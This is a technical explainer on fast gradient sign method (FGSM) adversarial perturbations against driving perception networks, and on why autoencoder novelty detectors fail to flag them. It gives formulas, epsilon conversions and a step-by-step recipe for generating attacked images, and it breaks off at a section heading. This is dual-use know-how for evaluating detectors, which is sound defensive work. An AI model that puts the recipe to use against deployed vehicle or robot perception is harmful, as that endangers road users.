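# Detecting small FGSM perturbations in images that look like training data, and why autoencoder novelty scores miss them

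## Perception networks, FGSM and novelty scores

A perception network is a neural network that turns a camera image into an output that a machine acts on. The output may be a class (such as "stop sign"), a segmentation map that labels every pixel as road, kerb or pedestrian, or a number such as a steering angle. Such networks can be accurate on ordinary images and still fail badly on an image that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a quick way to compute such an alteration.

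A common safeguard is a novelty detector, a program that runs alongside the perception network, gives each incoming image a novelty score, and raises an alarm when the score is too high. The score should rise as an image departs from the training distribution, the population of images from which the training data came. Often the score comes from an autoencoder, a second network that compresses images and rebuilds them. A novelty detector can miss FGSM perturbations because a slightly altered training image still looks like a training image, even though the perception network's output for it may be far off.

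### The loss and its gradient

The 2020 conference paper *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems*, by Chen, Yoon and Shao, used a fairly typical steering network. Its input is an image of 60 by 160 pixels. Five convolutional layers slide small filters across the image and respond to features such as lane edges. Their results pass through three fully connected layers of 100, 50 and 10 units, and a single output unit gives the steering angle.

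The network computes its output from the image and its weights, which are adjustable numbers written together as θ. To set the weights, engineers need a measure of error, called the loss. For an image x with correct answer y, the loss J(θ, x, y) is a single number that grows as the output moves away from y. Chen and colleagues used the squared error, so if the network outputs 5 degrees where the human driver steered 2, the loss is 9. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

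Backpropagation, an algorithm that works backwards through the layers, then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each weight, how fast J would rise if that weight rose a little. Training repeatedly moves every weight a small step against its gradient. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and use backpropagation to compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, written ∇x J, which has one entry for each pixel value. A positive entry means that brightening the pixel raises the loss, a negative entry means that darkening it does, and the size of the entry gives the strength of the effect.

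### The fast gradient sign method

Szegedy and colleagues had already found that image classifiers go wrong on images only slightly different from ones they classify correctly, but their way of finding such images was a slow numerical search. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with one line. They were then at Google, and presented the paper at a machine learning conference in 2015. The line is:

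x' = x + ε · sign(∇x J(θ, x, y))

FGSM computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, keeps only the sign of each gradient, multiplies it by a small number ε (epsilon), and adds the result to the image. Suppose three pixel values have gradients of 0.02, −3 and 0.5, and ε is 0.01. FGSM adds 0.01 to the first value, subtracts 0.01 from the second and adds 0.01 to the third, even though the loss is 150 times as sensitive to the second value as to the first. The attack limits how much each pixel can change but not how many pixels can change, so it changes every pixel by the full ε. If the loss were exactly linear around x, no other change within the limit would raise it more. The output can change a lot because many small changes, each chosen to raise the loss, add up.

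Adding ε to a pixel that is already white would give an impossible value, so implementations clip the result to the valid range, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer t can compute the gradient of the loss for t and subtract the FGSM step instead of adding it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives both the targeted and untargeted versions.

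FGSM is a white-box attack, so it needs full access to the network's weights. Chen and colleagues concede that an attacker will not always have them. But Goodfellow and colleagues report that one altered image often misleads several classifiers, even ones with different architectures or training data, so an attacker can work on a substitute network. Someone testing a detector for their own network already has the weights.

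### Pixel scales and the size of a change

An ordinary digital image stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Many programs divide these values by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1 and one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.0039. An ε of 8 on the stored scale equals 8/255, or about 0.031, on the 0 to 1 scale.

Published values of ε are easy to misread because papers use different pixel scales and don't always state them. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, quote results for ε between 2 and 32, which makes sense only on the 0 to 255 scale. Goodfellow and colleagues give 0.007 for their best-known picture, an attack on the image classifier GoogLeNet. They explain that this is one grey level after GoogLeNet converts pixels to real numbers; on the 0 to 1 scale, one grey level would be 0.0039. Chen and colleagues show a road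 image whose predicted steering angle changes from 0 to 26 degrees at ε = 0.001, but they do not state the pixel scale. If it was 0 to 1, the change was about a quarter of a grey level, and rounding the image to 8 bits would have removed it.

There are two usual measures of how large a change is. The largest-change norm, written ‖x' − x‖∞, is the biggest change to any single pixel value, and for FGSM it is simply ε. The Euclidean norm is the straight-line distance between the two images when each pixel value counts as one coordinate: square every change, add the squares, take the root. Each of the d pixel values in an FGSM image has moved by ε, so the sum of squares is dε² and the Euclidean size is

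ε√d

apart from a small reduction where clipping cuts a step short or a gradient entry is exactly zero. A greyscale image of 60 by 160 pixels has d = 9,600. At ε = 8/255 the Euclidean size is 0.031 × 98, or about 3.1. Two unrelated photographs of that size whose pixels typically differ by 0.25 lie about 24.5 apart. The Euclidean size grows with resolution while ε stays where it is, but the mean squared change per pixel value is always ε², here about 0.001, however large the image.

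### Another environment, or a small alteration

Chen and colleagues call two kinds of image novel. The first comes from a different environment than the training data. They trained a network on the Udacity dataset, which is road footage from Mountain View, California, and then showed it images of an indoor track for model cars. The second is an image d from the training environment with a perturbation ε added. It still looks like the same road to a person, but the network's prediction M(d + ε) differs significantly from M(d).

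Under these definitions, whether an image comes from another environment depends only on the images, but whether an alteration is adversarial also depends on the network M, because M's output has to change. The same altered image might make one steering network drive off the road and leave another on course, yet an autoencoder fitted to the images alone gives it the same score in both cases. Similar images can also require different actions when there is no attacker. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang, 2021) compares two similar pictures of pedestrians near a zebra crossing, where the car must stop in one but may drive on in the other.

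It makes sense to want one detector for both novel images and small FGSM perturbations, partly because the perception network does not flag either. Rausch and colleagues point out that a traffic-sign classifier assigns any camera image to one of its sign classes, and Goodfellow and colleagues found that networks are often highly confident in their wrong answers on FGSM images. The machine also cannot compute its actual error on the road, because nobody supplies the correct answer y. The sensible response is often the same in both cases, such as slowing down, falling back on cautious behaviour or alerting a human operator. Chen and colleagues regard the small perturbation as arguably the more important case for safety-critical systems.

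The single alarm doesn't identify what caused the failure, though. *Fare* (2025), which presents a framework for robots that navigate by camera, treats failures as out-of-distribution situations (images unlike the training data). But it argues that a robot should recognize the cause of a failure as well as detect it, because recovering from a failed sensor requires a different response than recovering when a person steps in front of the robot.

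### Autoencoders and reconstruction error

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder squeezes an image through a bottleneck, a layer with far fewer values than the image has pixels, and the decoder rebuilds the image from those few values. Engineers train it on clean images only, to make the rebuilt image x̂ match the original x. The reconstruction error is the mean squared difference between them:

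r(x) = (1/d) · Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Because the bottleneck cannot retain all the information in an image, the autoencoder learns mainly to preserve features that recur in the training images, such as the path of a lane or the position of the horizon. Ideally, familiar images are then reconstructed almost intact and unfamiliar ones are garbled, so r(x) can serve as a novelty score.

Using reconstruction error to detect unfamiliar inputs is older than deep learning. In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (1992), Pomerleau added a second set of outputs to a road-following network at Carnegie Mellon University. These outputs reconstructed the 30 by 32 input image from the same hidden units that produced the steering. He drove a quarter of a mile on a road that changed from a single lane to a two-lane street, and reconstruction error and steering error rose and fell together, with a correlation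 of 0.92. He measured reconstruction error as one minus the correlation between the input and reconstructed images, which ignores overall brightness and contrast. This high correlation comes from one stretch of road, with natural changes of scene and no attacker. *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification* (Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck, 1995) generalized the approach by training an autoencoder on examples of one class and treating anything it reconstructs badly as outside that class.

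Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, brought reconstruction-based novelty detection into robotics in its present form. Their robot used a deep network to predict collisions from camera images, and an autoencoder to decide whether to trust those predictions. The robot drove 50% faster than a cautious baseline in familiar surroundings. When the autoencoder flagged an image as novel, the robot went back to the cautious behaviour and collected new training data. The autoencoder shares nothing with the collision network, whereas Pomerleau's method reconstructed images from the steering network's own hidden units.

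Chen, Yoon and Shao objected to that separation in an earlier paper, *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (2019). Richter and Roy had tested a model race car in a hallway with little visual detail, but outdoors a stand-alone autoencoder also has to reconstruct clouds and shop signs that are irrelevant to steering. The method has nevertheless stayed in use, and *Detection of Anomalous Behavior in Robot Systems Based on Machine Learning* (2025) lists autoencoders among the widely explored tools for detecting anomalies in robots.

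The main alternatives compute their score from the perception network itself. A feature-based score measures how unusual the network's features are, without checking whether the prediction is right. Features are the values inside the network that represent the image, or maps derived from those values, such as a saliency map, which marks the pixels that contributed most to the output. A prediction-based score measures how the output behaves, or estimates how wrong it is likely to be.

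### Setting a threshold and counting errors

A novelty score needs a threshold before it can be used as a detector. According to Rausch and colleagues, Japkowicz and colleagues based the threshold on the largest reconstruction error of any training image, so a single unusual image can determine it. Richter and Roy instead used the 99th percentile of the training-set errors, so 1% of the training images lie above the threshold.

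Two rates describe the result. The false-positive rate is the share of clean images that the detector flags. The detection rate is the share of attacked images that it flags, and it means little without the false-positive rate beside it, because a detector that flags everything catches every attack. An invented example with ten clean images and five attacked ones shows the arithmetic (reconstruction errors in thousandths):

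| Images | Reconstruction errors |
|---|---|
| Clean | 2.0, 2.6, 3.1, 3.5, 4.0, 4.4, 5.1, 5.9, 7.0, 9.0 |
| Attacked | 2.9, 3.8, 4.7, 6.2, 8.9 |

With the threshold at 8.0, the detector flags 10% of clean images and 20% of attacked images. Lowering the threshold to 6.0 doubles both the false-positive rate, to 20%, and the detection rate, to 40%.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one. It does not depend on a threshold, and a value of 1 means perfect ranking while 0.5 is chance. The table contains 50 possible pairs of an attacked image and a clean one, and the attacked image has the higher error in 29 of them, so the AUROC is 0.58. A related measure, the separation, is the shift in mean score caused by the attack divided by the standard deviation of the clean scores. Here the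 attack raises the mean error from 4.66 to 5.30, which is a small shift compared with the clean scores' standard deviation of about 2, so the separation is roughly 0.3.

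## Making the test images: how a small FGSM step shifts the output

An FGSM test set for a novelty detector should contain images that still look like the training data but clearly change the perception network's output. A poor choice of ε, loss or pixel scale gives images that are visibly grainy or that turn back into the originals when saved. The network's gradient gives a rough estimate of how far a given ε will move the output.

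### The output shift to first order

Let f(x) be the network's output for image x, say a steering angle, and let g be the gradient of that output, rather than of the loss, with one entry gᵢ for each pixel value. For a small change δ to the image,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

This is the first-order approximation, which treats the network as linear around x. An FGSM step that aims to raise the output sets each δᵢ to ε · sign(gᵢ). Every term of the sum is then positive, and the output rises by

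ε · Σ |gᵢ|

The sum of absolute entries is the L1 norm of the gradient, written ‖g‖₁. Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each pixel value goes up or down by ε. Positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the average shift is zero, and the typical shift (its standard deviation) is

ε · √(Σ gᵢ²)

which is ε times the gradient's Euclidean norm, ‖g‖₂. The two altered images are equally far from the original, since every pixel value has moved by ε in both. The FGSM image moves the output further only because its signs match those of the gradient.

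With few pixels, FGSM shifts the output only slightly more than random signs do. If the three gradients from the earlier example (0.02, −3 and 0.5) were the output's gradients, FGSM at ε = 0.01 would shift it by 0.035 and random signs would typically shift it by 0.030, because one pixel dominates both sums. The ratio of the two shifts, ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂, ranges from 1, when only one pixel matters, to √d, when all d pixels matter equally. If the gradient entries follow a zero-mean Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is about 0.8σ. Then ‖g‖₁ is about 0.8σd, ‖g‖₂ is about σ√d, and the ratio is about 0.8√d. For a single-channel image of 60 by 160 pixels, d is 9,600 and the ratio is about 78.

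Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, prove the same relation for the loss, which to first order rises by ε times the L1 norm of its gradient. They also show that the shift grows with √d, where d is the number of inputs, because engineers normally give units with more inputs smaller starting weights. Goodfellow and colleagues had reasoned from a single linear layer that it grows in proportion to d. To test this on trained networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 photographs to as much as 256 by 256 by copying pixels, and trained a classifier at each size. The L1 norm still grew with √d after training, although training on attacked images weakened the growth and eventually removed it. Two steering networks with different input resolutions may therefore respond quite differently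 to the same ε.

Work on linear classifiers gives similar ratios. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) calculates that, to alter the class, random noise must be about √d times as large in Euclidean size as the smallest adversarial change that does so. For the road image, the ratio would be 98. This is higher than 78 because the most efficient step of a given Euclidean size follows the gradient itself, whereas FGSM discards the sizes of the gradient's entries and loses about a fifth of the effect. An attacker who can only move within a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as large as the smallest adversarial one. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a more cautious figure for a worked case with d = 2,500, in which random noise must be at least 15 times as large as the adversarial change.

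Random noise rarely resembles an attack, as an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues shows. Their network for reading handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. Another network, trained on images with ε randomly added or subtracted at each pixel, still misclassified 86.2% of them. Training on FGSM images and using a larger network reduced the error to 17.9%.

### A steering angle that moves by 26 degrees

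In the road image from Chen and colleagues, an FGSM step of ε = 0.001 moved the predicted steering angle from 0 to 26 degrees. If the network were linear over that step, changing the pixels by the same amount with random signs would typically move the prediction 1/78 as far, or about a third of a degree. Random noise would need an ε of about 0.078 to move it by 26 degrees. On the 0 to 1 scale, that is about 20 grey levels, enough to make the picture visibly grainy.

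The estimate of a third of a degree would fall to 0.2 degrees if the image had three colour channels, because d would be 28,800. If the gradient were spread equally over a tenth of the 9,600 pixels and were zero elsewhere, as might roughly happen when the steering depends on lane edges, the ratio would be 31 and random noise would move the angle by about 0.8 degrees.

Linearity fails for larger steps. Most image networks use rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so the network is linear only within separate regions of input space. A step that switches some units on or off moves the image into a region with a different gradient, where some of the signs that FGSM computed at x are wrong. An output with an upper limit, such as a class probability, also flattens as it approaches that limit.

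The steering network's output probably stops changing in proportion to ε at quite small values. Chen and colleagues trained their detector with ε = 0.02 because that value consistently changed the prediction. It is 20 times the value used for the pictured road, so a proportional shift would move the predicted steering angle for that road by 520 degrees, which is hardly believable. Their choice of the larger value also suggests that the pictured road was unusually sensitive.

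Simon-Gabriel and colleagues concede that higher-order terms could dominate for any finite step, but those terms didn't dominate in their CIFAR-10 experiments. At an ε of 0.5% of the pixel range, the average size of a classifier's gradient predicted its vulnerability almost perfectly, regardless of training method. This is good evidence for small steps on small classifiers, but it doesn't establish how a steering network behaves at a step of 8/255.

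A tester can check the linear estimate of the shift, ε‖g‖₁, by comparing it with the measured shift at several values of ε. If the measured shift is much smaller, an attack that recomputes the gradient at each step will usually shift the output more. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small signed steps and brings the image back within the ε limit after each. *Off the Rails* (2026), a study of attacks on driving planners, uses 20 steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255.

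### Choosing a direction for a steering network

Squared error needs some care. With J = (f(x) − y)², the gradient is

∇x J = 2(f(x) − y) · g

FGSM keeps only the sign of the gradient, so the factor f(x) − y only sets the direction of the step. If the network already steers slightly left of the human driver, the attack pushes it further left. If the prediction equals the label, the gradient is zero and FGSM returns the original image. This happens for every image when a tester without labels uses the network's own clean predictions as y.

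It is simpler to leave out the label and state the direction:

x' = x + ε · s · sign(∇x f(x))

where s is +1 for a larger angle and −1 for a smaller one. Running both directions also shows whether the network is easier to push to one side. For a particular wrong angle, the targeted version of FGSM works with the squared distance to that angle as the loss.

Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, also attack in a chosen direction and take the original prediction as the reference. They avoid the zero gradient by minimizing a different loss,

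(1/β) · exp(−s · (f(x + δ) − f(x)) / β)

with β set to 2. At δ = 0 the exponential equals 1, so the gradient is −s · g/β², which is zero only where g is. One of their illustrations shows a steering angle going from 0.1 to 21 degrees with a limit of 2 grey levels per pixel.

UniAda needs much more computation than FGSM because it passes over a whole driving video 250 times to find a single pattern that works throughout. The damage still depended heavily on the network. With pixel changes limited to a few grey levels, the average steering error was 29.2 and 25.6 degrees for two networks trained in a simulator, but 3.54 degrees for a third trained on the Udacity road footage. This may be partly because the third network also receives images of the motion between frames, which Zhang and colleagues left unaltered.

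### The procedure

1. Load the final weights, switch off any randomness that belongs only to training, and record the network's output for every clean image. Use images that neither the perception network nor the detector trained on.

2. Choose the loss and write down the label, direction or target that goes with it. For a segmentation network the usual loss is the cross-entropy averaged over all pixels.

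3. Choose ε in grey levels and convert it to the scale of the network's input. Many networks expect normalized pixels, from which a program has subtracted a mean and which it has then divided by a standard deviation. For the widely used ImageNet values, the standard deviations are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 for red, green and blue, so 8/255 becomes about 0.14 in normalized units.

4. Add the step and clip the result to the valid range. In normalized units the limits differ by channel; for red they are about −2.12 and 2.25. *Off the Rails* avoids this complication by altering the raw camera image on the 0 to 1 scale and computing the gradient through the later stitching and resizing.

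5. Repeat for several values of ε, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels. A single value can't show where the output begins to move or where a detector begins to respond.

6. Make a random-noise control. For each image and each ε, draw several patterns of random signs, clip them in the same way and record both the output and the detector's score. The control has the same size as the attack but should barely move the output. A detector that flags the two equally often is responding to grain.

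7. Save the images, load them again and run the network on the loaded files. Count an image as an attack only if its output now differs from the clean output by more than a tolerance fixed beforehand, and report how many images failed this test.

A sign pattern computed for a different image seems a better control than random signs because it keeps the texture of a real attack, but it may also shift the output. In one set of tests, UniAda's single patterns moved the steering by more than 3.5 degrees on 96.3% of the images. Zhang and colleagues had optimized those patterns to work across images, though, so an ordinary FGSM pattern should transfer less well.

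The tolerance in the last step depends on the model. For a classifier, it is natural to require that the predicted class change from right to wrong. For steering, Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful when the error exceeds a threshold, and they report results for four thresholds because no single one is obviously right. A large error on one frame does not necessarily take the car off the road. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites earlier work in which attacks hid objects from a detector more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the full driving system, which included tracking, planning and control.

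Leaving out the failed attacks also makes the detection rate easier to interpret. If an attack did not change the output, a detector that does not flag it has arguably made no mistake. The failed attacks and the control images are still worth keeping as a separate group to measure how often the detector flags harmless changes.

### Changes smaller than one grey level

An FGSM step of ε = 0.001 on the 0 to 1 scale is 0.255 of a grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image. It changes a pixel value of 120 to 120.255 or 119.745, and saving the image rounds either value back to 120. Rounding removes any perturbation with ε below half a grey level, or about 0.00196. A slightly larger ε of 0.002 changes the pixel by 0.51 of a grey level, which rounds up to 1, so saving nearly doubles the perturbation.

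Two details of the software change the outcome. Some programs drop the fraction instead of rounding it. An increase of 0.255 then vanishes, but a decrease of 0.255 lowers the pixel by a whole grey level, so the saved image matches neither the original nor the intended attack. The other detail is resizing. If a program has scaled the image down before the attack, the pixel values are no longer whole numbers. After rounding, a change of 0.255 then shifts about a quarter of the pixels by a full grey level and leaves the rest unchanged. Compared with a clean image resized and saved in the same way, the average change is about the size of the FGSM step, and much of the output shift can survive.

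A 60 by 160 pixel input has very likely been scaled down from a larger camera frame, so rounding may not have completely erased the 26-degree example. The safe approach is to measure the output again after saving the image. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), an influential paper on stronger attacks, does this for all its success rates. According to the paper, rounding rarely matters for FGSM at ε = 0.1 but can't be ignored for much smaller changes. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) treats the mismatch between real-valued and whole-number images as a problem in its own right, and warns that it can make both targeted and untargeted attacks fail.

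Rounding can erase an attack even when the perturbation limit is large. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) used an iterative attack with a limit of 8/255 and found that 7,370 of the 120,000 resulting images (6.1%) were identical to the clean image after saving. In 328 cases the search had found no harmful change and returned the original, and in the other 7,042 the change was so small that it rounded away. FGSM at 8/255 avoids this problem because it moves nearly every pixel by the full eight levels. A tester who uses an iterative attack without comparing the saved images to the originals will count clean images as attacks that the detector missed.

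A change of a quarter of a grey level is therefore a threat only where an attacker can alter the decoded values, meaning the numbers in memory after the program reads the image and before the network receives them. A sticker on a road sign or an altered 8-bit file can't produce it. Nguyen and colleagues study an attacker with this access. They assume someone has already broken into the software of a small self-driving car, and they insert the FGSM step after the program crops and normalizes each frame. Such an attacker could also overwrite the steering command directly, and Nguyen and colleagues test that attack too.

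Very small values of ε are still useful for measuring how sensitive a network is. Goodfellow and colleagues began their explanation of adversarial examples by arguing that a classifier has no good reason to respond to a change smaller than the precision of the image format. Deliberately rounding images to far fewer than 256 levels is also one way to look for attacks.

### Output damage at different values of ε

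*Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu, 2026) measures how FGSM affects a segmentation network, mainly using mean intersection over union (mean IoU). The IoU for each class is the area where the predicted and reference regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. Mean IoU is the average over classes, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement.

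| ε | Pixel accuracy | Mean IoU | Grey levels if ε is on the 0 to 1 scale | Grey levels if ε is in normalized units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 10.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 15.3 | 3.5 |
| 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 20.4 | 4.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 25.5 | 5.8 |

At the smallest ε that Sharawy and colleagues tried, mean IoU fell by more than half. Pixel accuracy fell more slowly, probably because large regions such as road are the last to be misclassified, while mean IoU weights all classes equally, whatever their size. They also report that several classes disappeared from the output.

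The last two columns are conversions, and they differ by a factor of more than four. Sharawy and colleagues normalize their images with the ImageNet values but don't state the scale of ε, so ε = 0.10 could be a slight change or a plainly visible one. They seem to have compared attacked outputs with the network's own clean output, because the score at ε = 0 is perfect and real segmentation networks don't match human labels perfectly. The table also has no random-noise row, so if the change at ε = 0.10 was 25 grey levels, part of the damage may have come from the size of the change rather than its direction.

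The original FGSM experiments used large steps by current standards. With ε = 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, or 64 grey levels, Goodfellow and colleagues made a simple linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of handwritten digits. They justified the large step by noting that the digits are almost pure black and white and that people can still read them. On CIFAR-10, ε = 0.1 gave an error rate of 87.15%, with an average probability of 96.6% on the network's wrong answers. They had preprocessed those images to a standard deviation of about 0.5, while raw pixels have a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 on the 0 to 1 scale. If the preprocessing only rescaled the images, the step was about 10 grey levels.

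Much smaller changes are enough when the attack is stronger. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested ordinary classifiers with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that search for the best perturbation over many steps. On CIFAR-10, one network's accuracy fell from 91.67% on clean images to 39.15% at 1/255 and 6.46% at 2/255. On photographs of birds at 224 by 224 pixels, accuracy fell from 73.72% to 0.15% at 1/255. The bigger drop on larger images fits the predicted growth with √d, but distinguishing 200 bird species is also harder than sorting pictures into ten classes. FGSM takes only one step, so it should reduce accuracy less at the same ε.

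With every ε converted to grey levels, the studies turn out to have tested very different attacks:

| Study | ε as given | Scale | Grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues, digits | 0.25 | 0 to 1 | 64 |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | preprocessed | roughly 10 |
| Simon-Gabriel and colleagues | 0.5% and 0.08% | share of pixel range | 1.3 and 0.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.001 and 0.02 | not stated | 0.26 and 5.1 if 0 to 1 |
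| Zhang and colleagues | 2 and 5 | 0 to 255 | 2 and 5 |
| Redgrave and Czajka | 1/255 to 8/255 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 8 |
| *Off the Rails* | 8/255 | 0 to 1 | 8 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 1 | normalized | 57 to 58 |
| Sharawy and colleagues | 0.02 to 0.10 | not stated | 5 to 26 if 0 to 1; 1 to 6 if normalized |

The ε of 1 in the car experiments is the second-largest change in the table, although a reader used to the 0 to 255 scale could mistake it for one of the smallest. At the other end, the 0.08% that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used in their resolution tests is a fifth of a grey level, so rounding to 8-bit values would remove it.

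### Which changes people notice

Redgrave and Czajka also tested how large ε can be before people see the change. They recruited 330 participants online and showed each one 50 bird photographs. The set contained ten pictures, each as a clean original and as attacked copies with ε at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants first saw examples of a clean, a heavily altered and a barely altered image, and then judged whether each photograph had been altered.

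Participants were poor at recognizing altered images when the perturbations were small. From 4/255 upwards a majority recognized them, and at 8/255 the recognition rate was over 80%. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that 8/255, a common limit in research, may be too noticeable for an attack to succeed, and that smaller perturbations are more dangerous where a human operator is watching.

The participants knew what to look for and saw several versions of the same bird, so an unprepared person glancing at a camera feed would probably notice less. A second user study, in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), found lower rates. It tested alterations meant to stop image generators from imitating a person's photographs. Volunteers saw 30 pairs of original and altered faces at each strength. They picked out the altered face no better than chance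 at 4/255 and 60.8% of the time at 8/255. The two studies used different pictures, attacks and questions, so neither gives a general threshold for visibility.

An ε limit alone doesn't show that a change is invisible. *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports average structural similarity scores of 0.85 at 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255, where 1 means identical. It does not claim that any of its perturbations are imperceptible. For test images that should pass as training data, 1/255 and 2/255 are the safest choices because they survive 8-bit saving and people in the bird study mostly missed them. At 8/255, a detector may be picking up noise that a person could have seen.

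## Scoring the images with an autoencoder: what the experiments found

Autoencoder scores are appealing in large part because building them requires only clean images. In driving experiments, autoencoders often flagged every image from an unfamiliar dataset but could not separate FGSM images from clean ones. A few studies report much better detection, usually with larger perturbations or other attacks.

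### The procedure

1. Split the clean images into a training set and a held-out set. Neighbouring frames of a driving video are nearly identical, so each drive should go entirely into one set.

2. Train the autoencoder on the clean training images only. *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* gives a small design that is easy to copy. It converts each 60 by 160 image to greyscale, scales it to the range 0 to 1, and passes the 9,600 pixel values through fully connected layers of 64, 16 and 64 units. The decoder therefore has to rebuild a whole road scene from 16 numbers.

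3. Compute the reconstruction error of every held-out clean image and set the threshold at the 99th percentile. Errors on the training images usually give a threshold that is too low, because the autoencoder has already fitted those images. With 1,000 held-out images, only ten lie above the threshold, so the true false-positive rate could easily be 0.5% or 1.5%.

4. Make attacked copies and random-noise copies of the held-out images, score them with the same autoencoder, and count how many exceed the threshold.

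5. Plot the clean and attacked scores as two histograms on the same axis, and compute the AUROC.

The histograms should compare attacked images with clean images in general, not each attacked image with its own original, because a detector on the road never has the original. FGSM might raise the error of every image slightly, but not enough to separate the attacked images from the clean ones.

### Images from other datasets

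Chen and colleagues tested four reconstruction-based scores on three sets of driving images. The first had more than 45,000 images from Udacity road footage. They cut the second, road footage from the driver-assistance company Comma.ai, to about the same size. The third came from their indoor track for model cars.

Two of the scores came from plain autoencoders and two from variational autoencoders. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder produces a mean and a spread for each bottleneck value, and the decoder works from values drawn at random from the distributions these define. Training adds a penalty that keeps the distributions close to a standard Gaussian. Chen and colleagues trained each type once on raw images and once on saliency maps, and set every threshold at the 99th percentile of the training errors.

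Training on one dataset and testing on another gave six pairings. Five methods, including the researchers' own trained detector, gave 30 results across these pairings. In 28 of them, the method flagged either every image or none. In the other two, the detection rates were 39% and 5%.

Some of the failures came from images that were too simple. The indoor scenes were much simpler than the Udacity roads, and the plain autoencoder trained on Udacity reconstructed them with a smaller error than its own training images, so it flagged none of them. The plain autoencoder trained on Comma.ai flagged all the indoor images, but the variational one that used saliency maps flagged only 5%. Reconstruction error partly measures how complicated an image is, so a low error doesn't prove that the image is familiar.

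These all-or-nothing results probably reflect dataset-wide differences, such as camera, lighting and scenery. They don't measure how well a score detects a subtle change to a familiar road.

### FGSM images and saliency maps

Chen and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on raw images could not distinguish FGSM-attacked images from training images, and the histograms of their scores overlapped heavily. Using saliency maps moved the histograms apart somewhat, but they still overlapped significantly. The researchers' own detector, trained partly on FGSM images, separated the two groups much better.

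The paper presents the attack results as histograms, without detection rates or an AUROC, and doesn't state the ε used. The histograms support the conclusion that the autoencoders performed poorly, but they don't show whether adding saliency maps would catch 5% or 50% of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

The saliency maps came from VisualBackProp, which the 2019 paper describes in more detail. After the steering network processes an image, VisualBackProp averages the feature maps within each convolutional layer. It enlarges the averaged map from the deepest layer to the size of the previous layer's map, combines the two, and repeats this until the map reaches the image's resolution. Pixels stand out where both the early and late layers responded strongly. The autoencoder then learns to rebuild these maps instead of the photographs.

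The researchers trained one network on real steering angles and another on random ones to check that the maps depended on what the network had learned. Only the first network's maps highlighted the edges of the road. VisualBackProp was also about ten times faster than comparable methods, which matters for a detector that has to process camera frames as they arrive.

The 2019 paper also switched the autoencoder's error measure from mean squared error to structural similarity. Mean squared error treats every pixel separately, while structural similarity compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows, here 11 by 11 pixels. In one example, the researchers added noise to one copy of a road image and brightened another so that both had a mean squared error of about 91 on the 0 to 255 scale, a typical change of 9.5 grey levels. The structural similarity to the original was 0.64 for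 the noisy copy and 0.98 for the brightened one.

An autoencoder trained on Udacity images, using saliency maps and structural similarity, scored about 0.7 on 500 held-out Udacity images and almost 0 on 500 indoor images, and it classified all the indoor images as novel. Mean squared error could not separate Udacity images with added Gaussian noise from clean ones, whether the autoencoder used photographs or saliency maps. Structural similarity separated them, but by less than it separated Udacity images from indoor ones.

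That experiment used noise, not FGSM. Chen and colleagues tested FGSM a year later, training their plain autoencoders with mean squared error and their variational ones with an ordinary reconstruction loss plus the penalty. They therefore seem to have left out the version trained with structural similarity, which had worked best on noise. It might have reduced the overlap, but neither paper shows whether it would.

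The 2020 paper also tested road images that were brightened but not attacked. The steering error grew with the brightness, but the reconstruction scores barely changed, even at a brightness factor of 1.3, which a person can clearly see. Chen and colleagues suggest that mean squared error is not very sensitive to such changes.

### A driving study that reports 93% detection

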